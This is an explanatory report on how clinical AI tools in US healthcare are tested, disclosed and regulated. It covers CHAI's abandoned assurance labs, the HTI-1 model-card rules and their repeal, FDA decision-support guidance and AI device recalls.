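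Fully independent labs are hard to find in such a small field. When BeeKeeperAI announced the service, it disclosed that Mount Sinai's medical school is an investor. The investment gives the school a reason to want developers to keep using the service, though not a stake in whether a particular heart-failure model passes. CHAI had also planned to put labs at members such as Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*. Some of these institutions develop AI themselves.

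CHAI's money came partly from organisations with an interest in the results. Its founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, and some start-ups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee (Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*). Charitable foundations also supported it. According to slides by Lucy Orr-Ewing, CHAI's director of strategy and policy, 75% of members describe themselves as "industry".

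### What happened to the network

In March 2024 Brian Anderson, a physician who had recently become CHAI's first chief executive, said he expected about 30 labs to be set up that year. He compared them to Underwriters Laboratories, whose sticker on an electrical device shows that it meets a quality standard, and to the product ratings in *Consumer Reports*. CHAI would publish a report card on every model the labs tested, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

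The Biden administration liked the idea, partly because the FDA lacked the staff and money to check so much software itself. Two senior federal health officials sat on CHAI's board as nonvoting members. In September 2024 the deputy health secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the administration would launch a national network of labs. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant.

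At CHAI's meeting in Las Vegas that October, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who the labs' main customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get access to the findings. Anderson was meanwhile telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year, but CHAI did not certify its first provider until the following May.

By then CHAI had already changed course. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the lab concept collapsed in early 2025, near the start of President Trump's second term, but CHAI did not announce a change until June. That month it introduced four more companies, Signal1, LensAI, ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum, and called them and BeeKeeperAI "assurance resource providers". The four new companies sell products that help a hospital manage the AI it uses. These products can be valuable, but the hospital still does its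 own oversight, and other hospitals learn nothing from it.

Anderson described the change as a matter of "naming conventions" and told members in June that the labs were "not dead". In October 2025 Becker's Hospital Review still reported that CHAI had certified two assurance labs (*Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*). Orr-Ewing's January 2026 slides listed certification as one of CHAI's four main activities. On 11 February a Signal1 representative told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was rebranding the programme and had asked the companies to immediately stop calling themselves certified. CHAI said it had replaced the scheme with a broader partner programme.

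### Why the plan failed

Anderson's explanation is that CHAI misjudged what its members wanted. It expected doctors and nurses to be most interested in testing before purchase, but found they cared more about monitoring after deployment. He recalled talking in early 2025 to one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to do the same for many more. Mara Lederman, a co-founder of Signal1, described a similar problem at health systems whose procedures worked for a pilot but would not work for 100 or 300 tools.

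Hospitals may well have wanted more help with monitoring, but that does not explain why CHAI dropped the testing. The JAMA proposal already included monitoring, so this demand was a reason to expand the labs' work. Small hospitals without analysts had more to gain from shared tests than the hospital in Anderson's example, but they had less money to pay for them.

A better-supported explanation is that nobody had agreed who would pay. CHAI's members raised the problem in October 2024, before the plan collapsed. When BeeKeeperAI opened, developers were supposed to pay, but none had a model in the queue. A lab that opened at UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts relied on a state grant of about $550,000 and $137,000 in private money (UMass Chan Medical School's *UMass Chan and MITRE launch Health AI Assurance Laboratory with MassTech grant*). It planned to have clinicians test products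 in simulated wards and clinics. In June 2025 it agreed to test and certify AI products with Red Cell Partners, an investment firm that builds start-ups (Healthcare Innovation's *UMass Chan, Red Cell Partners Collaborate on AI Assurance* (2025)). Such a partner may have a financial interest in good results.

Protecting companies' intellectual property was another difficulty, especially if the labs were inside academic medical centres. EscrowAI addressed much of this by hiding the model from the hospital, but it still opened without any models to test. Concerns about intellectual property may have deterred some companies, but addressing them was not enough to bring those companies in.

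The timing suggests that politics was not the main reason CHAI abandoned the labs. Republican lawmakers complained in June 2024 about FDA's role in CHAI and the influence of large technology companies, and both federal officials left the board the next month. But the Trump administration did not publicly attack CHAI as a would-be regulator until October 2025, months after CHAI had abandoned the labs. Anderson remembers his earlier meetings with the administration as friendly.

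The change of government could still have mattered indirectly. Days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a plan that raised the possibility of federal rules to support national testing. Without the prospect of such rules, vendors had less reason to pay for a test voluntarily.

Anderson's explanation is therefore fairly consistent with the missing payer. Hospitals had a reason to spend money on monitoring because they were already responsible for the tools they had bought. Vendors could sell without an independent test, so few had a reason to buy one. This doesn't mean that hospitals already had good evidence about the products. *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anderson was arguing that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that AI tools work. He was discussing state sandboxes, which let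 companies try out AI under a state's supervision, as a possible source of that proof.

### A smaller lab for heart and stroke software

Other organisations have continued with narrower versions of the idea. NIH (2026), the US medical research agency, published a recommendation for an AI assurance lab that would serve researchers instead of hospital buyers. In October 2025, the American Heart Association, a charity that writes treatment guidelines, announced a lab for commercial products. It runs the lab with Dandelion Health, a company that holds patient data from several health systems.

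The lab tests models that predict heart disease and related conditions, such as diabetes and kidney disease, before or after FDA clearance. Dandelion uses its own data to measure each model's technical performance, and a panel of experts then reviews the results. A further report estimates the model's economic effect on a customer. Developers pay for the review, and the association had a few models waiting at launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25*.

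Dandelion can also assemble records of patients who resemble those at a particular hospital. This could give a small hospital a better idea of how a model would perform there, without requiring it to hire analysts. But the records come from other hospitals, so Dandelion might miss differences in how staff work even if the patients match.

A result from the lab on EchoGo Heart Failure, software made by Ultromics, became public in July 2026 (*AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier*, Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2026). The software looks for a form of heart failure that doctors often miss because the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. Using past records, the lab estimated that EchoGo could have found the condition an average of 263 days earlier in patients whose diagnosis was delayed.

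The lab also modelled the possible effects of earlier diagnosis. For every 10,000 patients over five years, it projected 477 lives saved, 406 fewer hospital admissions and 564 fewer emergency visits. It also projected up to $1.9 million in extra revenue for health systems over the same period.

These projections depend on what doctors would have done with an earlier warning. The modelled effect on deaths is large, about one life saved for every 21 patients, so a hospital should want to see the assumptions behind it. Ultromics' announcement, *American Heart Association AI Assessment Lab Report*, gives no figures for sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value. It does disclose that the heart association's venture fund had invested in Ultromics, and states that the lab operates independently of the fund.

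The lab is now called AI TORCH. Its page on the American Heart Association's website offers webinars, including some case studies, but no list of products with their results. A hospital cannot use it to compare EchoGo with a competitor or find out which models did badly.

An earlier Dandelion Health project, *Free Public Service for Algorithm Audits*, had a similar limitation. It offered to test models that read heart tracings or chest scans. Charitable foundations paid for the tests, so developers could find faults for free. Dandelion ran the models on data from three health systems with about 10 million patients between them, and sent each developer a confidential report. It promised never to publish the participants' names.

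Dandelion Health's *Dandelion Releases Report on AI Bias and Health Equity* summarizes its tests of models that read heart tracings. It reports that many performed equitably, but with significant exceptions, especially among older and rural patients. The testing found important faults, but a rural hospital reading the summary would learn only that some models might fail its patients, not which ones to avoid.

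### How to stop vendors gaming the test

Even an independent lab can give a misleading result if the vendor knows what the tests will cover. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest US vendors of health records software, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The government alleged that the company had cheated on federal certification tests and paid some customers to promote its product.

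Vendors had to pass these tests at an independent body approved by the health department. The software had to be able to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its program. The software passed without the ability the test was meant to measure.

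The government also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for drug interactions. The settlement did not determine whether eClinicalWorks was liable. The lawsuit came from Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, not from the body that certified the product. Delaney received about $30 million.

The case is a warning for AI assurance labs because ONC's certification programme used ISO 17025, the standard CHAI chose for its draft rules. That standard can help make a lab competent and impartial, but it does not make the test unpredictable. An AI vendor could train its model on the test patients, choose an easy data set, or submit a better version than the one it sells.

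A lab can prevent the first kind of cheating by drawing cases at random from records that the vendor has never seen. If the drug database had contained 1,000 codes, a program that knew only 16 would have had a 98% chance of failing on one code chosen at random. For an AI model, the lab should include patients whose records were created after the vendor trained the model.

The lab should also choose the patients, the definition of the disease and the measures of success, based on how hospitals will use the product. Dandelion's free service left the choice of outcomes and measures to developers. A developer can advise on technical requirements, but it should not be able to exclude patients on whom hospitals will use its product.

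Labs should also limit how many times a vendor can retake a test. Suppose a sepsis alert really catches 75% of cases, and to pass it must catch at least 80 in a test of 100 patients with sepsis. It has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor can take five such tests with new patients each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 55%. Labs should therefore register every test before it begins and publish every result, including failures.

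Hospitals would also need to check that they were installing the version the lab had tested. EscrowAI's record of model versions could let them do this if the vendor also gave the hospital a way to identify the version it received. Labs should test the software again after a major update. They should also sometimes test software already running in hospitals, without telling the vendor in advance.

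The eClinicalWorks settlement imposed this kind of supervision after the fact. For five years the company had to pay an outside organisation to assess its quality controls and report on them twice a year. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated software for free and let them move their data to another vendor without penalty.

The government could impose these terms because certification affected federal payments, which meant false certification could lead to false claims for public money. A voluntary lab has much less power over a vendor that cheats. The vendor can also choose which lab to pay, and it has little reason to choose a strict one unless hospitals insist on strict testing.

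## The case for compulsory disclosure by vendors

Assurance labs struggled partly because vendors could sell software without having it tested, and could withhold the results if they did test it. Compulsory disclosure removes that choice. Its supporters argue that hospitals must be able to tell bad software from good before they can reject it, and that many vendors will not help them tell the difference unless the law requires it.

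Suppose two companies offer sepsis alerts at the same price. One spent two years collecting records from 20 hospitals, and its alert catches 80% of cases. The other used records from a single hospital, and its alert catches 55%. If a hospital sees only two confident sales presentations, the first company can't charge more for its extra work and has little reason to keep paying for it.

Voluntary disclosure may not solve this. In theory, the company with the best results would publish them, hospitals would suspect any company that stayed silent, and the next best would publish too, until only the worst stayed silent. But each company can pick the measure that flatters its product, and many hospitals have nobody on staff who would notice what is missing. A hospital that gets its alert along with its record system may not be comparing vendors at all. Requiring every vendor to answer the same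 questions helps with the first two problems but does little about the third.

Like shared testing, disclosure saves work, because a vendor answers once for all its customers. Nonalgorithmic adds that a hospital can keep the answers and later compare what the vendor promised with what the tool did.

A disclosure rule might have helped with the first version of Epic's sepsis alert, because each hospital could have seen whether anyone outside Epic had tested it. Some hospitals would have switched it on anyway, but their committees would have known they were relying on Epic's own results.

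ONC wrote compulsory disclosure into its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024. The agency expected greater openness to build trust in predictive tools and encourage developers to make them fair, valid, effective and safe.

### What the rule required

HTI-1 applied to predictive decision support, which DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) describes as technology that supports decisions by learning relationships from training data and then producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition applied regardless of the tool's risk or purpose. It covered a sepsis alert driven by a trained model, but not an alert that fired whenever a patient's temperature passed 38.5°C, because a person had written that rule. Dashboards, order sets, patient lists and reminders could also count if a trained model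 drove them, according to *Healthcare Reform*, a summary from the Alabama chapter of the health IT society HIMSS.

The duties fell on companies that sold certified record systems, and only for tools they supplied as part of those systems, including other companies' models. They did not cover models that a hospital had built itself or had bought separately and connected to the record. For those models, the record system had to provide fields where the hospital or the other company could enter the same information, but nobody had to fill them in. ONC had proposed making record systems flag missing information from other parties but dropped this from the final rule, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports.

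This was a large gap, though the rule still reached record-system vendors, the most common source of these tools.

For each covered tool, the vendor had to provide 31 pieces of information, which the rule called source attributes. They fell into nine groups.

| Group | What the vendor had to describe | Items | Items it could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer and contact details; who funded the development; what the output means; what type of output it is | 4 | None |
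| Purpose | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; role in the decision | 4 | None |
| Cautions | Tasks, situations or patients to avoid; known risks and limitations | 2 | None |
| Development | Who was in the training data and who was left out; use of demographic, social and health-assessment data as inputs; how representative the data were; how relevant they were to the place of use | 4 | None |
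| Fairness process | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it managed or reduced bias | 2 | None |
| External validation | Where the tool was tested outside its original data; who tested it; how representative those patients were; how the test worked | 4 | All 4 |
| Performance | Validity and fairness on data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness on outside data; studies of the effect on patients | 5 | The 2 on outside data and the studies |
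| Monitoring | How and how often the developer checks validity, and the same for fairness; validity and fairness on local data | 4 | The 2 on local data |
| Updates | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance after finding a problem | 2 | Both |

A vendor could mark 11 of the 31 items as unavailable, including every measure of how the tool performed away from the vendor's original data. ONC allowed this because a new tool may not have any outside results yet, but those items would be the most useful to a buyer. A vendor could comply without testing its alert outside the hospitals that supplied the training data.

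The rule did not specify how to measure validity or fairness, so one vendor could report sensitivity and positive predictive value while another reported only an AUROC. It also set no minimum score, so a vendor could supply an alert that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases as long as it described the alert accurately.

HTI-1 also required vendors to analyse each covered tool for risks to its validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. To analyse the robustness of a sepsis alert, for example, a vendor might check what happens to the score if laboratory results stop arriving for two hours. Vendors then had to reduce the risks they found, though they could choose how, and set policies for acquiring, managing and using data.

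### Who could see the information

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the descriptions had to be in plain language and that users could reach them through a direct display or a link. The rule guaranteed access to "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital could give access to the committee that reviewed its AI tools without showing every nurse the statistics. Those users could also edit the entries, for example to add the hospital's own results after a silent trial.

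The public could see only a summary of the vendor's risk management. The rule entitled only existing users of a record system to see the 31 attributes, so it gave a hospital choosing between two systems no right to see both sets. Disclosure was therefore more useful for deciding whether to switch on an existing supplier's tool than for choosing a supplier. These limits also made it hard for researchers to compare products or publicise a weak one, which reduced the pressure on vendors.

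Vendors had to have the information ready by 31 December 2024. From 1 January 2025, they also had to keep it under review and up to date as a condition of certification.

ONC enforced the rule through the certification programme. It authorised private bodies to test record systems and follow up complaints, and it could also review a product itself. A vendor that fell short would normally have to agree a plan to correct the problem. If the vendor did not, ONC could suspend or end the product's certification. Ending it would have been a severe step that also penalised the vendor's customers, because hospitals need certified record systems to avoid losing Medicare money. The process did not require anyone to rerun a model on patient records to check the vendor's figures.

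### What a sepsis alert's entry could tell a buyer

The entry below is for an invented alert and shows only some of the 31 items.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | A score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes; the alert fires at 40 |
| Intended use | Early warning of sepsis in adults on general wards |
| Role in the decision | Informs the clinician, who decides whether to test and treat |
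| Cautions | Do not use in maternity or intensive care |
| Training data | 210,000 adult stays at three teaching hospitals, 2018 to 2021 |
| Performance, same source | Sensitivity 78%; positive predictive value 20%, counted by stay; 5% of stays involved sepsis |
| Fairness, same source | Sensitivity between 74% and 80% in each racial and ethnic group |
| External validation | Not available |
| Performance on local data | Not available |
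| Updates | Reviewed once a year |

Within minutes, a committee could rule out the maternity ward and see that nobody had reported a test outside the three teaching hospitals. A small hospital that records vital signs less often would have good reason to be cautious, and if it went ahead, it would know that a local test had to come first.

The committee could also estimate the workload. The figures imply that about 16% of patients without sepsis set off the alert. If only 2% of stays at the buying hospital involve sepsis, and the alert otherwise performs as described, every 1,000 stays will produce about 16 correct warnings, 161 false ones and four missed cases. Only about 9% of flagged patients will have sepsis, less than half the share in the vendor's entry. The hospital can ask its nurses whether that workload would be tolerable before starting a six-month silent trial. The committee could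 not make this estimate if the vendor had reported only an AUROC, which would also have complied with the rule.

Even the fuller entry would omit the information most important to the hospital, including whether the alert would catch 78% of cases on its own wards, whether it would fire before doctors already suspected sepsis, and whether patients would do any better. The hospital could not use the entry to tell which of two alerts is more accurate if their developers defined sepsis differently. It could also miss a fairness problem, because the entry does not give the number of patients in each group. The hospital would also have to trust that the vendor had reported its results honestly.

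A "not available" entry is still useful, mainly because it exposes gaps in the evidence and lets a hospital reject an unsuitable tool cheaply. But a hospital too small to run its own test may learn from the entry that it has a problem without gaining any way to solve it.

### Did anyone use it?

The continuing duty began on 1 January 2025, and ONC's proposal to remove it appeared in the Federal Register on 29 December of the same year. That left little time to find out whether disclosure changed anything. The hospital survey by Chang and colleagues can't show this, because it describes how hospitals evaluated AI in 2023 and 2024, before the duty began.

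The main evidence in the dispute is ONC's observation, as Nonalgorithmic reports it, that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. This is easy to believe, because a nurse who gets a sepsis warning needs to look at the patient, and a list of the hospitals that supplied the training data won't help with that. If the rule was meant to help clinicians judge individual warnings, it probably failed.

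But low use at the bedside is weak evidence of whether the information helped hospitals choose tools. In a hospital with 2,000 clinicians and a ten-person AI committee, an entry read only by the committee would reach about 0.5% of the staff, yet it could still stop the hospital from switching on a bad alert. To judge the rule as a check on vendors, ONC would need to know how often committees read the entries, how often they refused or restricted a tool because of them, and whether vendors improved products to avoid disclosing poor results.

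The quality of the entries matters as well. Certification could show that a record system was able to present the 31 items, but a vendor could satisfy several of them with a vague sentence about its commitment to reducing bias. Vendors had some reason to be vague, because describing a tool's weaknesses frankly could reduce sales, and a vague description was unlikely to lose them their certification. Counting completed fields would therefore exaggerate how much buyers had learned. A better study would ask people who review AI tools to read a sample of entries and say which ones changed their decision.

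Nonalgorithmic defends disclosure by pointing to WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit showed that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the pilot's six AI vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied care, and Nonalgorithmic argues that the source attributes existed to reveal this kind of interest.

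The example supports checking vendors more than it supports asking them to describe themselves. WISeR's problems came to light because Medicare kept its own records of what the software did and a lawsuit made them public. HTI-1's disclosures covered who had funded a tool's development, which is narrower than how the vendor makes money from its use. A vendor's own description probably would not have revealed that clinicians were approving more than half of the cases its software had declined to approve.

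### The repeal

The HTI-5 rule ends these duties. ONC took comments on the proposal until 27 February 2026, released the final version on 26 October and published it two days later. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, or 1 January 2027 for a few provisions. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December for the AI changes, and ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had also scheduled them for the rule's main effective date. Until then, vendors must still provide the source attributes and manage risks.

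HTI-5 covers much more than AI. It removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back from ONC's proposal. The final rule still removes AI disclosure, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on the removal opposed it.

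Some of those commenters argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers, because the information was mainly for the governance, procurement and safety teams that decide whether a hospital should use a tool and check it afterwards. This seems right for most of the 31 items. Details of the training data, outside testing and the update schedule are much more useful to someone reviewing a product than to someone treating a patient. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency, according to Nonalgorithmic, but removed the requirement.

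ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It expects lighter certification rules overall to bring new companies into the market for record systems and give hospitals more choice. Both sides appeal to competition, but supporters of HTI-1 think it needs informed buyers, while ONC now puts more weight on having more sellers.

The rule burdened vendors, but its design limited the burden. A vendor should already know what its tool is for, who should use it and which patients were in the training data. It could mark the expensive evidence, such as tests at other hospitals, as unavailable. Risk management was probably harder work, particularly for a vendor with dozens of models to review and keep up to date. The rule may also have discouraged record-system vendors from including other companies' tools in their products, since they would then have had to answer for those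 tools. Developers had complained about the workload and tight deadlines, according to Healthcare IT News. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, said it was pleased with several of the changes but did not single out the one on AI.

ONC's remaining argument was that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. Neither fully replaces HTI-1, since many tools fall outside FDA's device review and the federal rule covers only discrimination. HTI-1 was useful partly because its definition of the tools it covered did not depend on these legal boundaries. If a hospital's record-system vendor supplied both a sepsis alert and a model that predicted missed appointments, the hospital could see the same 31 headings for each.

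### How much the repeal saves

News coverage of HTI-5 often mentions savings of about $1.55 billion. That figure is the total for the whole rule over all future years, and the AI change is only one part of the rule. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the health department expects net savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, continuing indefinitely. The department discounts later years at 7%, so a dollar saved next year counts as about 93 cents today. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives roughly the published total.

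AI disclosure accounts for only part of this saving, because the 14 deleted criteria and the other revisions save money too. Even the full $108.1 million a year is only about $18,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, or perhaps two months of a data analyst's pay. A hospital that wants the same information after the repeal will have to ask each vendor for it, negotiate the request into a contract and chase the answers. If enough hospitals do this, they could easily spend more than vendors save. The repeal costs hospitals little if most of them never used the information. The economic case therefore depends on how much committees used the entries, which ONC's point about clinicians at the bedside does not address.

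ONC could have kept a shorter list. The rule required a lot of description but made the most informative results optional. A list of ten items, including sensitivity, positive predictive value and results from at least one test at an outside hospital, would have been quicker to read and more useful to a buyer. It might not have been cheaper, since the outside test would have been compulsory. But it would have addressed the complaint that nobody read the cards, and hospitals would not have had to obtain everything themselves.

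### What remains

ONC has kept the certification criterion for decision support in a reduced form. According to Pennic, it removed the parts on source attributes, access to them and risk management, along with the duty to keep all of this up to date. The removals Pennic lists do not include the criterion's basic functions, such as letting authorised hospital staff choose which decision-support tools to activate. A certified record system will therefore still have to support these tools, but its vendor will no longer have to explain how the predictive ones were developed or how well they work.

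Vendors can continue to publish the information voluntarily, and some probably will, since they have already written it. CHAI's model card gives them a ready-made format. But vendors with good results may keep their entries current while others let theirs lapse, and hospitals without an AI committee may not notice the difference. A hospital that relies on the existing entries should save a copy before 28 December, along with each tool's version number. Otherwise it may have no record of what the vendor said about a model still running on its wards.

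## The case for government regulators

ONC's disclosure rule let a vendor supply a weak alert as long as the vendor described it accurately. A regulator with authority over the product itself can make the vendor produce evidence before the first sale, keep the product off the market if the evidence is poor, and order a recall if patients later come to harm.

These powers protect patients even at hospitals that don't test the AI tools they buy. Suppose a company offers 300 hospitals a sepsis alert that misses half of all cases. Thirty test it and turn it down, and the other 270 buy it. If FDA had refused to clear the alert, none of the 300 would have it, and patients at hospitals with no analysts would benefit most.

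A regulator can also notice faults that a single buyer would miss. A hospital that sees two odd failures in a year may reasonably attribute them to chance. If 200 hospitals see two each and report them all to one agency, its staff can compare 400 cases.

Regulators don't depend on vendors for business. CHAI's labs needed developers to hire them, and a hospital may want to stay on good terms with the company that runs its record system. Device companies pay the FDA fees for reviewing their products, but they can't take their applications to a more lenient agency. A legal requirement to do proper studies also helps the companies that already do them, because their competitors can no longer save money by skipping them.

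All of this applies only to software that FDA regulates, so the case depends heavily on where the law draws the line.

### Which software counts as a device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, under the legal definition quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The definition depends on intended use, not technology, so a sepsis alert can be a device whether it was built from hand-written rules or learned from patient records.

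In 2016, Congress wholly or partly removed five kinds of software from this definition, including decision support. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists the other four as administrative software, healthy-lifestyle software, patient records, and software that stores or transfers data. The table shows how FDA applies the four conditions outlined earlier for decision support to a sepsis alert.

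| Test | How FDA applies it | Result for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns; a routine blood pressure reading is acceptable, but a continuous stream of readings is a pattern | Depends on the alert |
| Medical information | The software must use information whose relevance to care rests on well-understood, accepted sources | Depends on the alert |
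| Recommendation | The software should offer information or options, not a specific diagnosis or instruction | Fails, because it singles out one condition |
| Independent review | The professional must have enough information and time to examine the reasons for the recommendation | Fails, because sepsis needs urgent action |

The sepsis alarm that Faruq and Deoras use as an example fails only the recommendation and review tests, but failing one test is enough to make software a device. Another of their examples, software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to spot patients who are getting worse, fails all four tests because FDA treats the repeated readings as a pattern. A sepsis alert that relies on frequent vital signs could fail all four for the same reason.

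The FDA considers urgency because people tend to rely too much on automated advice, especially when they have little time to think. A nurse might act on a false alarm, or might fail to act on worrying symptoms because no alert has fired. The second error is harder to notice afterwards.

For less urgent tools, the review test gives vendors a reason to disclose how their products work. FDA recommends that they describe the inputs, the training data and the results of clinical studies in plain language, and flag missing patient information. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's guidance, describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. FDA would treat the tool as a device because the developer does not tell doctors exactly what it takes from the patient's record, how the cases were spread across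 sites and ethnic groups, or which factors led to the recommendation.

A vendor that wants to avoid device regulation thus has to give clinicians some of the information that ONC will no longer require. But the vendor initially judges for itself whether it has given enough. If it decides that its product passes all four tests, it can start selling without asking FDA to agree.

### The January 2026 change

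FDA relaxed its reading of the recommendation test on 6 January 2026. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the test, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other three tests. For example, this policy covers a tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, FDA would still regulate it, because the doctor would have too little time to review the answer.

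The agency also stopped counting urgency under the recommendation test but still counts it under the review test, so the change makes little difference to sepsis alerts.

FDA issued the new version without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Martin Makary, then the commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now be sold without FDA review.

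Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the previous 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote and was holding back useful software. A doctor can usually question a ten-year risk estimate before acting on it, so FDA may be right to spend its time elsewhere. But the doctor can't tell from one patient whether the estimates are accurate on average, and after the change there may be no outside body that checks.

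### How FDA clears a device

Most AI devices reach the market through a process called 510(k). The company chooses a similar product that is already legally on sale and shows that the new product has the same intended use, and that any technical differences do not make it less safe or effective. If FDA agrees that the two are substantially equivalent, the company can sell the new one.

A product with no suitable predecessor can instead go through the De Novo process, in which FDA creates a new category and sets conditions for it. Sepsis ImmunoScore took this route. Later products in the category have to meet the same conditions, so one careful review can raise the standard for a group of vendors.

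More than 96% of AI devices have come through 510(k), according to hospital-industry figures reported by 24x7. Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves time and money, since the company doesn't have to prove everything from scratch. But performance could decline with each comparison. If one alert catches 80% of cases, FDA might accept a second that catches 77% as equivalent, then a third that catches 74% because it is close to the second. FDA can prevent this by setting a minimum for the category instead of relying only on comparison with the previous product.

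The 510(k) process also does not require a prospective test, in which researchers choose the patients and measures first and then follow what happens. A company can often rely on past records, which have the weaknesses described earlier, or in some cases report no clinical test.

### What the recall record shows

The best evidence on what happens to AI devices after FDA clears them comes from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024 they checked 950 AI devices against FDA's recall database. They also read FDA's public summaries to see whether each device had a prospective trial, a test on past data, or no reported clinical validation.

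Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these, and delay or loss of a function caused another 44. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7, after the researchers allowed for medical specialty, type of company and when FDA had cleared the device. Once recalled, they also had more recalls each:

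| Clinical evidence | Average recalls per recalled device |
|---|---|
| None reported | 3.4 |
| Test on past data | 1.9 |
| Prospective trial | 2.0 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that FDA could require prospective tests, or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Their results support requiring some clinical test more clearly than requiring a prospective one, since devices tested only on past data had about as few recalls as devices tested in a trial. The groups were small, though, and recall counts don't measure how much a device helps patients.

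Both supporters and critics of the FDA can use these figures. Each recall means that somebody found a fault and the company had to address it for every customer, which a hospital acting alone could not have achieved. But many of these faults appeared so soon after clearance that better testing might have caught them before sale. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were also still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

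The study has important limits. Some of the devices are machines that contain AI, and 27 of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards that probably had nothing to do with a model. It also left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. A company may also have done tests that do not appear in FDA's summary. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

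A low recall rate does not prove good performance. Ward staff notice if an alert stops working, but they may not notice if it works as designed and misses 40% of sepsis cases. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason. Another may be that these companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can report a fault.

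FDA also publishes information from its reviews that hospitals usually keep private when they review products for purchase. When FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis alert, it published how many sepsis cases the alert missed in its study. Anyone can read those figures for free, including a rural hospital with no data analyst.

### What hospitals want from FDA

Hospitals themselves have asked FDA to do more about generative AI, which produces text, images or other new content. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions for the public.

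The FDA suggested judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that suggests wording for a doctor to check would need less evidence than one that orders a drug. Before sale, a device would go through a "competency assessment", loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. The company would run it on standard test cases and then confirm its performance in clinical use. Monitoring after sale would depend on the level of risk.

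FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

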